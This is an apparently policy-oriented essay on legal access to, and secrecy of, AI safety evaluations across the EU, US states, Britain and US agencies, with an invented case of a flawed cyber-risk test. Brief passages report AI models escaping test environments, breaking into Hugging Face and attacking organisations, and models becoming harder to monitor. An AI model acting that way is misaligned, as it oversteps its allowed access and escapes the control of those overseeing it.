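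| UK AI Security Institute | No | Yes, but it needs the developer's agreement before release | Nothing |
| CAISI (United States) | No | Yes, but it needs the developer's agreement before release | Nothing |

### What the AI Office can do

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control among these risks. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. For models on the market before August 2025, it must wait until August 2027, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*.

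The AI Office can ask developers for the records they have to keep, including evaluation results, and for any other information it needs to check their compliance. If the information is insufficient, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk to the EU, for example after a warning from the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts.

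A regulation in force since 10 August governs these evaluations. Its text on EUR-Lex requires the Commission to specify the technical means and conditions of access. The law firm CMS noted that the draft let the Commission demand access to a model's source code, weights and hosting infrastructure. That would be close to the deepest access Charnock and colleagues described.

The AI Office's job includes checking whether a developer's results are right. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules, refusing access or supplying misleading information. A developer that carelessly reported a false score could be fined. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal.

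Officials and outside experts must protect trade secrets and source code. A developer facing a fine can see the Commission's file, subject to limits on confidential information, and reply to the preliminary findings. It can then challenge the decision in the EU courts. The developer is therefore in a better position than a party excluded from a closed material procedure.

Outsiders have fewer rights. A campaign group that wanted to challenge in court the AI Office's decision to clear a model would usually have to show that the decision concerned it directly and individually, which is difficult. Anyone in the EU can ask for Commission documents, but the courts have let the Commission presume that whole categories of investigation files should stay closed, without examining each document. This presumption resembles the class claims that British ministers gave up in 1996. If the courts extended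 it to files under the AI Act, the public might not see even the harmless parts of an evaluation.

### Reports under the Code of Practice

Many developers follow the EU's Code of Practice, but the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

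Under that chapter, a developer sends the AI Office a report on each of its most advanced models, normally by the time it releases the model in the EU. The report describes the evaluations, the safeguards and the reasons for going ahead. It also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so officials can see some of what the model wrote. The AI Office can ask for more. Developers publish a summary only if necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can leave out sensitive commercial information.

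Five samples would expose a test that was badly designed throughout, but they could easily miss occasional scoring errors. If the testers had scored six of 60 answers incorrectly, a random sample of five would miss all six about 58% of the time.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that three nonprofits, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, sent an open letter to EU leaders. They warned that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including evaluation results.

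The AI Office receives these reports unredacted, unless a national security law that applies to the developer requires redactions. If the US government classified a finding about a model's ability to break encryption, for example, an American developer might have to remove it from its report to the EU. The AI Office could still test the model itself, but it might not know what to look for.

### The expected investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic

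The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of the most advanced models had to answer additional questions about their safety duties.

Two incidents from the summer soon became the main test of these powers. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. In October, *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Euronews, that the Office had found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. In November, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the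 EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. No official has publicly concluded that either company broke the law.

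The companies may have a good defence. The Act, as quoted by Apollo Research, does not cover research, testing or development of models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent as put into service because it had escaped during testing. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that an anonymous Commission official accepted that the Act does not apply to testing itself, but replied that it does apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. According to Euronews, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

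Scannell's reading fits the quoted words better, because they refer to a model's release, not the harm it does. The virus comparison is a reason to give the Commission this power, but it doesn't show that the Act already does. The Commission would have a better case if the companies had already released any of the models involved. People familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, but the Commission would still have to show that the same exemption doesn't apply.

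The exemption should not stop the AI Office from obtaining ordinary evaluation results for a released model. A developer that sells a model in the EU has to document its testing, much of which will have taken place before release. The law is less clear about a model that a company uses internally but never sells. Apollo Research argues that the exemption covers only the period before any deployment, internal or external, but accepts that there is some uncertainty about general-purpose models.

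### California and New York

California's SB 53 may reach some of the models that the EU cannot. The law took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to companies that develop very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of any outside evaluators.

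Under SB 53, a developer can redact its public report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as it safely can, it must describe the type of information it removed and explain why. It must also keep the full version for five years. This is a little like a Vaughn index, except that a court reviews a Vaughn index as part of a lawsuit, while the developer can redact its report without anyone else's approval.

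The state's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. The Attorney General could therefore sue over a misleading account of an evaluation and ask for the unredacted report as evidence.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a developer would not have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face on that ground unless somebody was hurt.

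New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on a rewrite modelled on SB 53, and the legislature passed the changes in 2026. The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

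In both states, only the attorney general can seek these penalties, so a member of the public who suspected that a company had reported a false score would have to persuade them to act. Both laws exempt trade secrets from disclosure. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, thinks this exemption creates its own problems. But it also makes the laws easier to defend in court, as xAI's challenge to another California law shows.

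### xAI's trade-secret claim

That law, AB 2013, also took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources, its purpose and whether it contains personal information. It has no exemption for trade secrets. The law does not cover evaluation results, but a summary could help outsiders work out whether a model's training data included the test questions.

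xAI argues that its choice of data, and the way it uses the data, are trade secrets that would lose their value if competitors learned them. Trade secrets can count as property under the US Constitution, and the government must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. xAI also argues that the law is too vague and violates its freedom of speech.

The company makes the property claim in two ways. It first argues that forced disclosure is an outright taking, as if the state had seized its land to build a road. Hattingh knows of no trade-secret case in which this argument has succeeded. He also doubts that the summary would reveal any real secret, since a company could, for example, say that it filters its data without explaining how. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published summaries.

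xAI's second argument is more conventional. Even if California has not taken the property outright, it may have interfered with it so much that it owes compensation. A court deciding this would consider how much money xAI would lose, what public purpose the law serves, and whether xAI could reasonably have expected to keep the information secret when it invested in it. Hattingh doubts that the loss would be large and points out that California has long required companies to disclose things like the chemicals in cleaning products. AI was also a new industry with few rules, so xAI had little reason to assume that none would follow.

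Hattingh accepts some of xAI's points. The law covers models released since 2022, so a company cannot avoid it by leaving California now. Giving the information to a regulator in confidence might also serve part of the public interest without revealing it to competitors. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

*Ruckelshaus v Monsanto Co.* (1984), the first case to treat trade secrets as constitutional property, concerned safety data that a pesticide maker had given to a regulator. The US Supreme Court held that Monsanto had no constitutional complaint about data it submitted when the law allowed disclosure. But Monsanto could seek compensation if the government disclosed trade secrets it had submitted during the several years when the law promised confidentiality. An American regulator that promised to keep AI evaluations secret could therefore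 owe developers compensation if it later disclosed trade secrets in them. It would be safer to tell developers from the start which parts it might publish.

### Testing by agreement in Britain and the United States

The UK's AI Security Institute has no statutory power to demand a model or a developer's results. It has obtained early access through voluntary agreements, which companies can decline to renew. In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, promised legislation within a year to make these agreements binding and give the Institute more independence. Parliament had not passed it by the end of 2025 and does not seem to have done so in 2026.

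The Institute's agreements can limit what it says about a company's secrets. The Official Secrets Act 1989 also makes it a crime for civil servants to disclose certain information if doing so would damage security. No statute requires the Institute to publish its findings. Because it does not license models, outsiders will rarely have a decision to challenge by judicial review, though they can request its records.

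The American equivalent is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI, which was already working with OpenAI and Anthropic, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements are voluntary, and no federal law requires the companies to submit their models.

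On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the models it tested. The pause would last while the government implemented President Trump's executive order on advanced AI, according to Gizmodo's summary of the Journal report, *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Officials worried that criminals or hostile states could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to keep testing and to share its findings within government.

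The executive order moved important work elsewhere by putting the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in charge of the classified testing process. Senator Ted Budd pointed out in a letter to Cairncross and another White House official that the NSA's director would decide when to share the test results with developers and researchers (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He asked the White House to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". The Brennan Center, a policy institute, doubted whether the cybersecurity agency could do its part, because the administration had cut the agency's staff by a third.

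The halt was either partial or temporary. On 23 July, CAISI and the AI Security Institute published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%. Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that the assessment did not name the American models. Readers could learn that a Chinese model was well behind, but not which American model was most dangerous. National security might explain why the names were withheld, but the result is also convenient for a government that wants to promote American AI.

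Other American agencies can demand information. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of an Axios report. A company can ask the commission to withdraw or narrow such a demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the commission has to ask a court to enforce it. The documents normally stay confidential during the investigation. The government can use these demands to obtain evaluation records from a company that declines to work with CAISI, but only if the records are relevant to possible breaches of consumer or competition law.

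### Whether secret review can earn public trust

One argument for confidential review is that an evaluator can give officials the full details of a cyberattack without giving them to criminals. Another is the old argument that a developer may be more candid if competitors will not find out what it admits.

Recent events only partly support the argument about candour. Voluntary agreements have let government institutes test models before release, which they could not have forced developers to allow. But promises of confidentiality did not get the AI Office enough information, and it had to use its legal powers after OpenAI and Anthropic gave it documents voluntarily. The Scientific Panel has also raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported, according to Euronews. Compulsion, however, might make developers as wary of written records as the engineers at ICI and Unilever were.

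Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian think tank Cato in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues against secrecy because the point of government evaluation is to give the public a second opinion on a company's safety claims. If outsiders don't know who the evaluators are or what criteria they use, people have to take the word of the government and the company. They may suspect that officials approved one model because its developer was politically favoured, or blocked another to punish its developer.

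Secret testing can still be useful. The AI Security Institute could find a flaw in a model and persuade the developer to fix it, which would make users safer even if they never heard about it. Governments also test models to learn which computer systems they need to protect. But Londoño is right that secret testing gives the public little reason to trust an approval, especially since a regulator that has made a mistake has an obvious incentive to keep quiet.

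Londoño accepts that governments should withhold details that would help someone carry out a cyberattack, but wants them to publish the criteria and the definition of the models they cover. Evaluators could also usually publish basic facts about how they ran each test, so that outsiders could see when a test was too weak to support the verdict. The AI Office already receives much of this information under the Code of Practice, so publishing it would take developers little extra work.

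Londoño also asks whether a company would still be liable if it made a false safety claim and the government approved the model anyway. A developer sued over such a claim would probably cite the approval in its defence. The claimant would then want to know how the government had tested the model, and officials might refuse to say.

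## One withheld evaluation taken through three procedures

### An invented case

The following case is invented. A government institute tests a new AI model, Heron, and concludes in a 40-page report that Heron crosses the institute's threshold for cyber risk. A model crosses the threshold if it breaks into a simulated company network without human help in more than 25% of attempts. Heron succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, or 30%.

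Two pages of the report give the conclusion, ten describe the tests and scores, and sixteen contain transcripts of working attacks. Six describe Heron's safeguards, which the developer explained to the institute in confidence, and the last six set out the testers' doubts.

The report also contains an unnoticed mistake. In four of the successful attempts, the test software had left an administrator's password in a file that Heron could open. The password appears only in the transcripts. Without it, those attempts might have failed, and the score would then have been 8 out of 40, or 20%, which is below the threshold.

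A minister receives the report and approves Heron for use in hospitals and benefit offices anyway. The announcement does not mention the evaluation. A charity learns from the institute's list of completed tests that the report exists and suspects the results were bad. It applies for judicial review, arguing that the minister ignored the institute's findings or approved the model irrationally, and asks for the report.

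The charity has no automatic right to see the evaluation. The two sides in a judicial review do not routinely exchange documents as they would in a claim for damages. But the government must explain candidly how it made the decision, and the judge can order it to disclose a document needed to decide the case. Suppose the judge accepts that the evaluation is needed.

### The claim to immunity

The minister claims public interest immunity (PII) and signs a certificate explaining in general terms how the report could help hackers. A sensitive schedule, which only the judge may read, describes the danger page by page. The judge could uphold the claim without reading the report, but would probably read it, since it is only 40 pages long.

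The judge accepts the minister's assessment of the harm because the assessment is rational, then weighs that harm against the charity's need for the evidence. The charity badly needs the evaluation's conclusion, which would give an attacker little help. It has little need for the transcripts, because its case concerns what the minister knew, not how Heron breaks into networks. The judge would probably release the conclusion and perhaps the scores, let the government withhold the transcripts, and restrict details of the developer's safeguards to a confidentiality ring.

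If the judge upheld the claim for the whole report, the charity might lose because it could not prove that the institute had warned the minister. A one-sentence gist saying that the institute had told the minister Heron crossed the threshold would largely solve this problem. That is relevant because Lord Sales and Lord Stephens told courts to consider what a gist would contribute to their task.

Neither ruling is likely to expose the mistake. The judge reads the transcripts to see whether they are dangerous, and could easily miss the password. The charity never sees the transcripts, and if it learns that Heron scored 30%, it has no reason to doubt a figure that helps its case.

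### Whether the approval was lawful

After ruling on immunity, the judge has to decide from the remaining evidence whether the minister acted lawfully. A real case shows how this might go. In January 2026, the Housing Secretary approved a new Chinese embassy at Royal Mint Court in London without first showing neighbouring residents two security documents. One was a two-page summary of the embassy's security measures. In the other, the engineering firm Arup modelled the effects of vehicle bombs. It warned that a large bomb behind the embassy might make the neighbouring homes collapse, and strongly recommended protecting the windows.

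Neither document had been before the public inquiry into the plans. An MP drew them to the Housing Secretary's attention after it closed. He read both but decided he did not need to share them. The residents argued that this was unfair. Mrs Justice Lieven (2026), in *RMCRA v SSHCLG*, rejected their claim because the secrecy had not materially harmed their case. The local council had already published a summary of the blast findings, and the residents' own consultant had made much the same points. She also thought it highly likely that the Housing Secretary would still have granted planning permission if the residents had commented on the documents. The residents plan to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Campaigners to appeal rejection of legal challenge over grant of planning permission*.

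Arup had assumed a bomb went off and had not estimated how likely this was. The Housing Secretary relied on police advice that such an attack was relatively unlikely. The minister who approved Heron could reason similarly. The institute measured what Heron could do when told to attack a network, but the hospitals might use a version with strict filters and no internet access. The approval could therefore be lawful despite the institute's finding if the minister had considered the report and had a sensible reason for going ahead.

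If the minister never considered the report, the approval could be unlawful even though Heron's score should have been below the threshold.

The charity is better placed than the residents in one respect, because nobody has published a summary of Heron's results. But the residents had a right to take part in a planning inquiry, whereas the charity may have had no right to comment before the minister approved the model.

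### The closed hearing

If the court allows a closed material procedure (CMP), the government gives the judge the full report, officials' advice to the minister, and statements from the testers. A special advocate reads all of this on the charity's behalf, but the charity and its own lawyers see only the open evidence and perhaps a gist of the closed material. Information about the developer's safeguards might not qualify as national security material, so it might still need a confidentiality ring.

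The judge can now use the report to decide the case. If an official had told the minister that Heron "passed", the judge could compare that advice with the report, and the special advocate could cross-examine the official about it. The open judgment might state only whether the minister had taken proper account of the institute's findings. The details would go into a closed judgment that the charity could not read.

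The special advocate might notice the password in the transcripts, but would have no reason to point it out, because the charity's case depends on Heron being dangerous. The government's lawyers would have a reason, because exposing the error would help their case, but they don't know to look for it. They rely on the institute to explain the tests, and the institute made the mistake.

Even if the mistake came out, the judge would not have to work out Heron's true success rate. English courts can cancel a decision because of a mistake of fact, but normally only if the correct fact is uncontentious and objectively verifiable. This mistake also made Heron look worse, so it cannot explain why the minister approved Heron.

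The closed procedure in the LetterOne case took 19 months from application to judgment. If a case about Heron took as long, the hospitals might replace Heron with a newer model before the judgment.

### The regulator

For the third procedure, suppose Parliament has created a regulator with powers like those of the EU's AI Office. Britain has no such body. The regulator demands the report, the transcripts of all 40 attempts, the test software and the version of Heron that the institute tested. Its engineers check every successful attempt and a random sample of the failures. They find the password, remove it from the software and run the test another 40 times. Heron succeeds nine times, a rate of 22.5%.

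That is below the threshold, but not by enough to show that Heron's true success rate is below it too. If the attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 11% to 38%. If the true rate were 20%, the regulator would need around 300 attempts to show with similar confidence that Heron was below the threshold.

The regulator publishes its finding in one of four fixed terms: confirmed, refuted, not confirmed or not testable. Heron's result is "not confirmed". Each notice also gives the model version, the threshold, the old and new scores, the number of attempts and the kinds of information withheld.

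Fixed terms make it harder for a developer or minister to negotiate over the wording. But they are crude, and a careless reader could take "not confirmed" to mean that Heron is safe. The regulator could put its fuller reasoning in a closed report for the institute and the minister. Public inquiries can already work in a similar way. According to the Omagh Bombing Inquiry's *Ruling on the applications for the appointment of special advocates*, the chairman may produce both an open and a closed report.

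The regulator does not decide whether the approval was lawful, but the charity could use the regulator's notice in court as proof that the institute had found Heron above the threshold. But the notice would also help the government argue that the minister would have approved Heron anyway, and courts normally refuse to cancel a decision if the outcome would very probably have been the same.

The public would still have to trust the regulator's engineers. If the charity doubted the notice and asked to see the engineers' work, the regulator might refuse, and a court might then need closed evidence to review its decision.

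| | Public interest immunity | Closed material procedure | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes in | The certificate, the schedule and, if the judge wants it, the report | The report, officials' advice and witness statements | The report, all transcripts, the test software and the model |
| Who reads the whole report | The government and probably the judge | The government, the judge and the special advocate | The regulator's staff, as well as the government |
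| What the charity gets | The certificate and any pages or gist the judge releases | An open judgment and perhaps a gist | The public notice |
| Question answered | May the government withhold the report? | Was the approval lawful? | Is the finding correct? |
| Chance of finding the password | Very low | Low | High |

### If the minister and the developer disagree

Suppose the minister wants to release the report but the developer objects. *Wiley* lets the minister release it without claiming immunity, and a court would normally accept that decision. The developer could still ask for a confidentiality ring to protect its trade secrets. It would have a stronger objection if some pages came from an intelligence agency, because another minister would be responsible for those.

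The developer might also stop sharing information with the institute. That risk would give the minister reason to think carefully before releasing the six pages on safeguards, but not to withhold the institute's own conclusion.

If the developer wants secrecy but the minister is neutral, the minister does not sign a certificate. The developer can ask the court to withhold the report, but a judge would be reluctant to rely on its word about national security. The judge should not ignore the danger either. In the Thompson inquest, Lord Sales and Lord Stephens held that the coroner had a duty to protect national security even if the parties did not raise it, and should have asked the minister for evidence. A judge who saw working attacks in the Heron report would probably ask for that evidence too, and the minister would then have to take a position.

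### A minister with a conflict of interest

The minister who certifies that disclosure would be harmful may also be responsible for promoting the AI industry. Britain's science department both supports AI companies and contains the AI Security Institute. In the Heron case, the minister has another reason to prefer secrecy because the charity is challenging the minister's own decision. The certificate may still be honest, and the attacks in the transcripts are dangerous whatever the minister's motives. But a minister in this position could exaggerate the danger of releasing the conclusion, and the court would have to accept any rational assessment.

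Planning law deals with a similar conflict when a local authority applies to itself for permission to build. Cornerstone Barristers' *High Court finds breach but declines to quash* (2026) describes a challenge to the City of London's plans to demolish parts of the Barbican Estate. The ruling reinforced the need for such an authority to separate its roles as developer and decision-maker. The court found a breach but let the permission stand, so even a clear rule may not change the result.

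The government could adopt a similar separation without legislation. For example, the Home Secretary could assess the harm from releasing Heron's attacks, using evidence from officials who had no part in approving the model. Both ministers would belong to the same government and might want to avoid embarrassment, but separate officials would at least have to examine the claim. Courts defer to ministers partly because ministers can consult every agency concerned, so a judge should be more sceptical of a certificate based only on advice from the team that promotes AI.

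### Public bodies that disagree about the danger

Suppose the institute considers Heron dangerous, but the National Cyber Security Centre thinks ordinary defences would stop its attacks. The Supreme Court's advice to follow the responsible minister wouldn't settle this, because it concerns the harm from disclosing a document. In judicial review, the minister could lawfully prefer either view if there were good reasons for it. The regulator could do more to resolve the disagreement by running Heron against a network with the defences the Centre had in mind.

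A nuclear dispute shows why it matters whether the body that sees a danger can go to court. A planning appeal had allowed 32 homes inside the emergency zone around AWE Burghfield, a nuclear weapons site in Berkshire. The site's operator challenged the permission with the nuclear regulator's support, and the government conceded the case in January 2024 (Francis Taylor Building, *Secretary of State Concedes Challenge to Planning Permission*, 2024). An independent regulator could bring a case like this, but the AI Security Institute realistically could not, because it is part of a government department and cannot sue its own minister.

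One department may also keep a secret from another. In November 2025, the Home Secretary approved secret measures to protect telecommunications cables near the Chinese embassy site. Two months later, the Housing Secretary approved the embassy. He said he had not known about the Home Secretary's decision. The residents argued that he should have considered the cost, whether China should pay, and possible roadworks.

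Dingemans and Lieven (2026), in *R (Royal Mint Court Residents’ Association) v Secretary of State for Housing*, held that this ground was not arguable. The measures were a matter for the Home Secretary, who had not raised the cables as an objection to the embassy. The judges decided this without learning what the measures were. The government had said it would need a closed hearing if they let the argument proceed.

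By analogy, a minister might lawfully approve Heron without knowing about another department's secret tests. The argument would be weaker for Heron, because the tests would concern the danger of the product the minister was approving, not separate work by another department. The judges also did not decide whether the Housing Secretary should have enquired further.

### Secret evidence at planning inquiries

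English planning law has its own procedure for secret evidence. Witnesses at a planning inquiry normally speak in public, and anyone can read the documents. But under section 321 of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, a minister can restrict evidence about national security or the security of a building to named people if, in the minister's view, making it public would be against the national interest.

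The Attorney General can appoint a lawyer to represent the people excluded, and the minister can make someone with an interest in the secret evidence pay for that lawyer. If Parliament adopted the same rule for AI, the developer could have to pay for the charity's special advocate.

*The Planning (National Security Directions and Appointed Representatives) (England) Rules 2006* set out the representative's job. The minister must publicise a request for secrecy and give any representative already appointed at least six weeks to respond. The representative takes instructions before seeing the secret evidence. They can question witnesses about it, go on site visits and discuss the evidence with whoever supplied it. In the Heron case, the charity's representative could therefore ask the institute and the developer directly how the tests worked.

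According to the *Explanatory Memorandum to the Planning (National Security Directions and Appointed Representatives)* (Department of Constitutional Affairs and Department for Communities and Local Government, 2006), the government copied this role from the special advocates in immigration cases. The power to restrict evidence had existed since 1982, but no minister had used it by 2006, because the government's own building projects had been outside the planning system. Wales included a similar power in *Part 4 Examining Applications* of its 2024 infrastructure legislation.

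The inspector who runs the inquiry may have help from a specialist assessor. Under the *Modifications to the Town and Country Planning (Inquiries Procedure) (England) Rules 2000*, both put any discussion of secret evidence in a closed part of their reports. The inspector must also explain any disagreement with the assessor's closed findings. An inspector without technical training would therefore have to give reasons for overruling the assessor, although the public could not read those reasons.

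The main weakness of this procedure is that it gives the minister too much control. The minister decides whether the evidence should be secret, leads any hearing on that question and then usually decides the planning application. The minister can also avoid the procedure. In the embassy case, the Housing Secretary considered a section 321 direction for the two security documents and decided he did not need one.

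Nuclear planning also shows how a company's private calculations can determine a public decision. A local council must set the emergency zone around a nuclear site on the basis of the operator's recommendation. In March 2020, West Berkshire's council increased the minimum radius of the Burghfield zone from 1,600 to 3,160 metres. The extension covered much of a 700-hectare site where the owners had hoped for 15,000 homes. They complained that outsiders did not know the reasons, as Landmark Chambers' *Queen's Bench Division (Administrative Court) [2021] EWHC 289 (Admin)* explains. Their challenge failed. A minister who relied on an AI developer's unpublished test results would give the public a similar reason to complain.

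### Possible reforms

The simplest reform would be to require judges to read an AI evaluation before allowing the government to withhold it. The Supreme Court could adopt this rule by relaxing the test in the Heathrow case, and individual judges can already choose to read a report. The rule could apply only to final evaluation reports, because the government might otherwise object that judges would soon have to read far too much. In *Al Rawi*, it thought it might have to consider immunity for 140,000 documents. Requiring judges to read a report would not make them any better at finding mistakes in it, so a judge who upheld the government's immunity claim should state publicly that nobody had checked the results.

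A technically trained special advocate would be more likely to notice the password. The Attorney General could appoint one without new legislation wherever Parliament already allows closed evidence. It would be hard to find lawyers who have security clearance, understand AI testing and have never worked for the developer or the institute. Pairing an ordinary special advocate with an independent, security-cleared engineer would be easier.

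The charity probably could not use its own technical lawyer. In August 2026, the High Court excluded a former officer's security-cleared lawyers from secret evidence. It accepted that they were skilled at handling such material but thought they might still reveal something by accident, according to Solicitor News' *High Court rejects further Green Hearings disclosure*.

An independent assessor would have no reason to hide an error that hurt the charity's case. Judges can already appoint assessors, but Parliament would probably have to authorise one whose written report stayed secret, or allow new court rules to do so. A judge who did not understand the evidence might adopt the assessor's view, which the charity could not challenge. The planning rule on disagreements would not prevent this, because it requires reasons only from an inspector who rejects the assessor's findings. Letting the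 special advocate question the assessor in the closed hearing would be a better safeguard.

Gists would be more useful if they had to include the model's version, the number of attempts, the threshold, the score and any known faults. A judge could order this in a particular case after weighing the harm, but only Parliament could make it a general rule, because the Justice and Security Act does not guarantee the excluded party a gist.

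Human rights law might not help the charity either. *Hard core public authority prerogatives and disclosure in national security cases* (2026) reports that a British woman in a Syrian camp had no right to a gist when she challenged the Foreign Secretary's refusal of consular help. Her claim fell outside the article of the European Convention on Human Rights that protects fair trials.

The government could reasonably argue that even a score helps hackers choose which model to use. But the AI Security Institute already publishes such scores, so this argument would not justify secrecy in every case. Parliament could let a minister omit a required fact after persuading a judge that disclosing it would be dangerous. In the Heron case, the charity would have learned from a gist that the model succeeded in 12 of 40 attempts, but not that four of those successes were doubtful.

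Courts would also need to rule before the model became obsolete. Judges can already speed up urgent cases, and the court ruled in the embassy case a little over six months after the Housing Secretary's decision. But only Parliament could set a binding deadline linked to a model's release.

Such a deadline could encourage the government to delay. In the Thompson inquest, the government won partly because the dispute had lasted past Parliament's deadline. Parliament could remove that incentive by suspending the approval if the court had not ruled in time. A charity might then bring a weak case just to block a model, but judges already refuse permission for claims that are not arguable. The developer might also replace Heron to escape the ruling, so Parliament could apply the ruling to the next version too, unless the developer showed that the new version behaved differently in the same tests.
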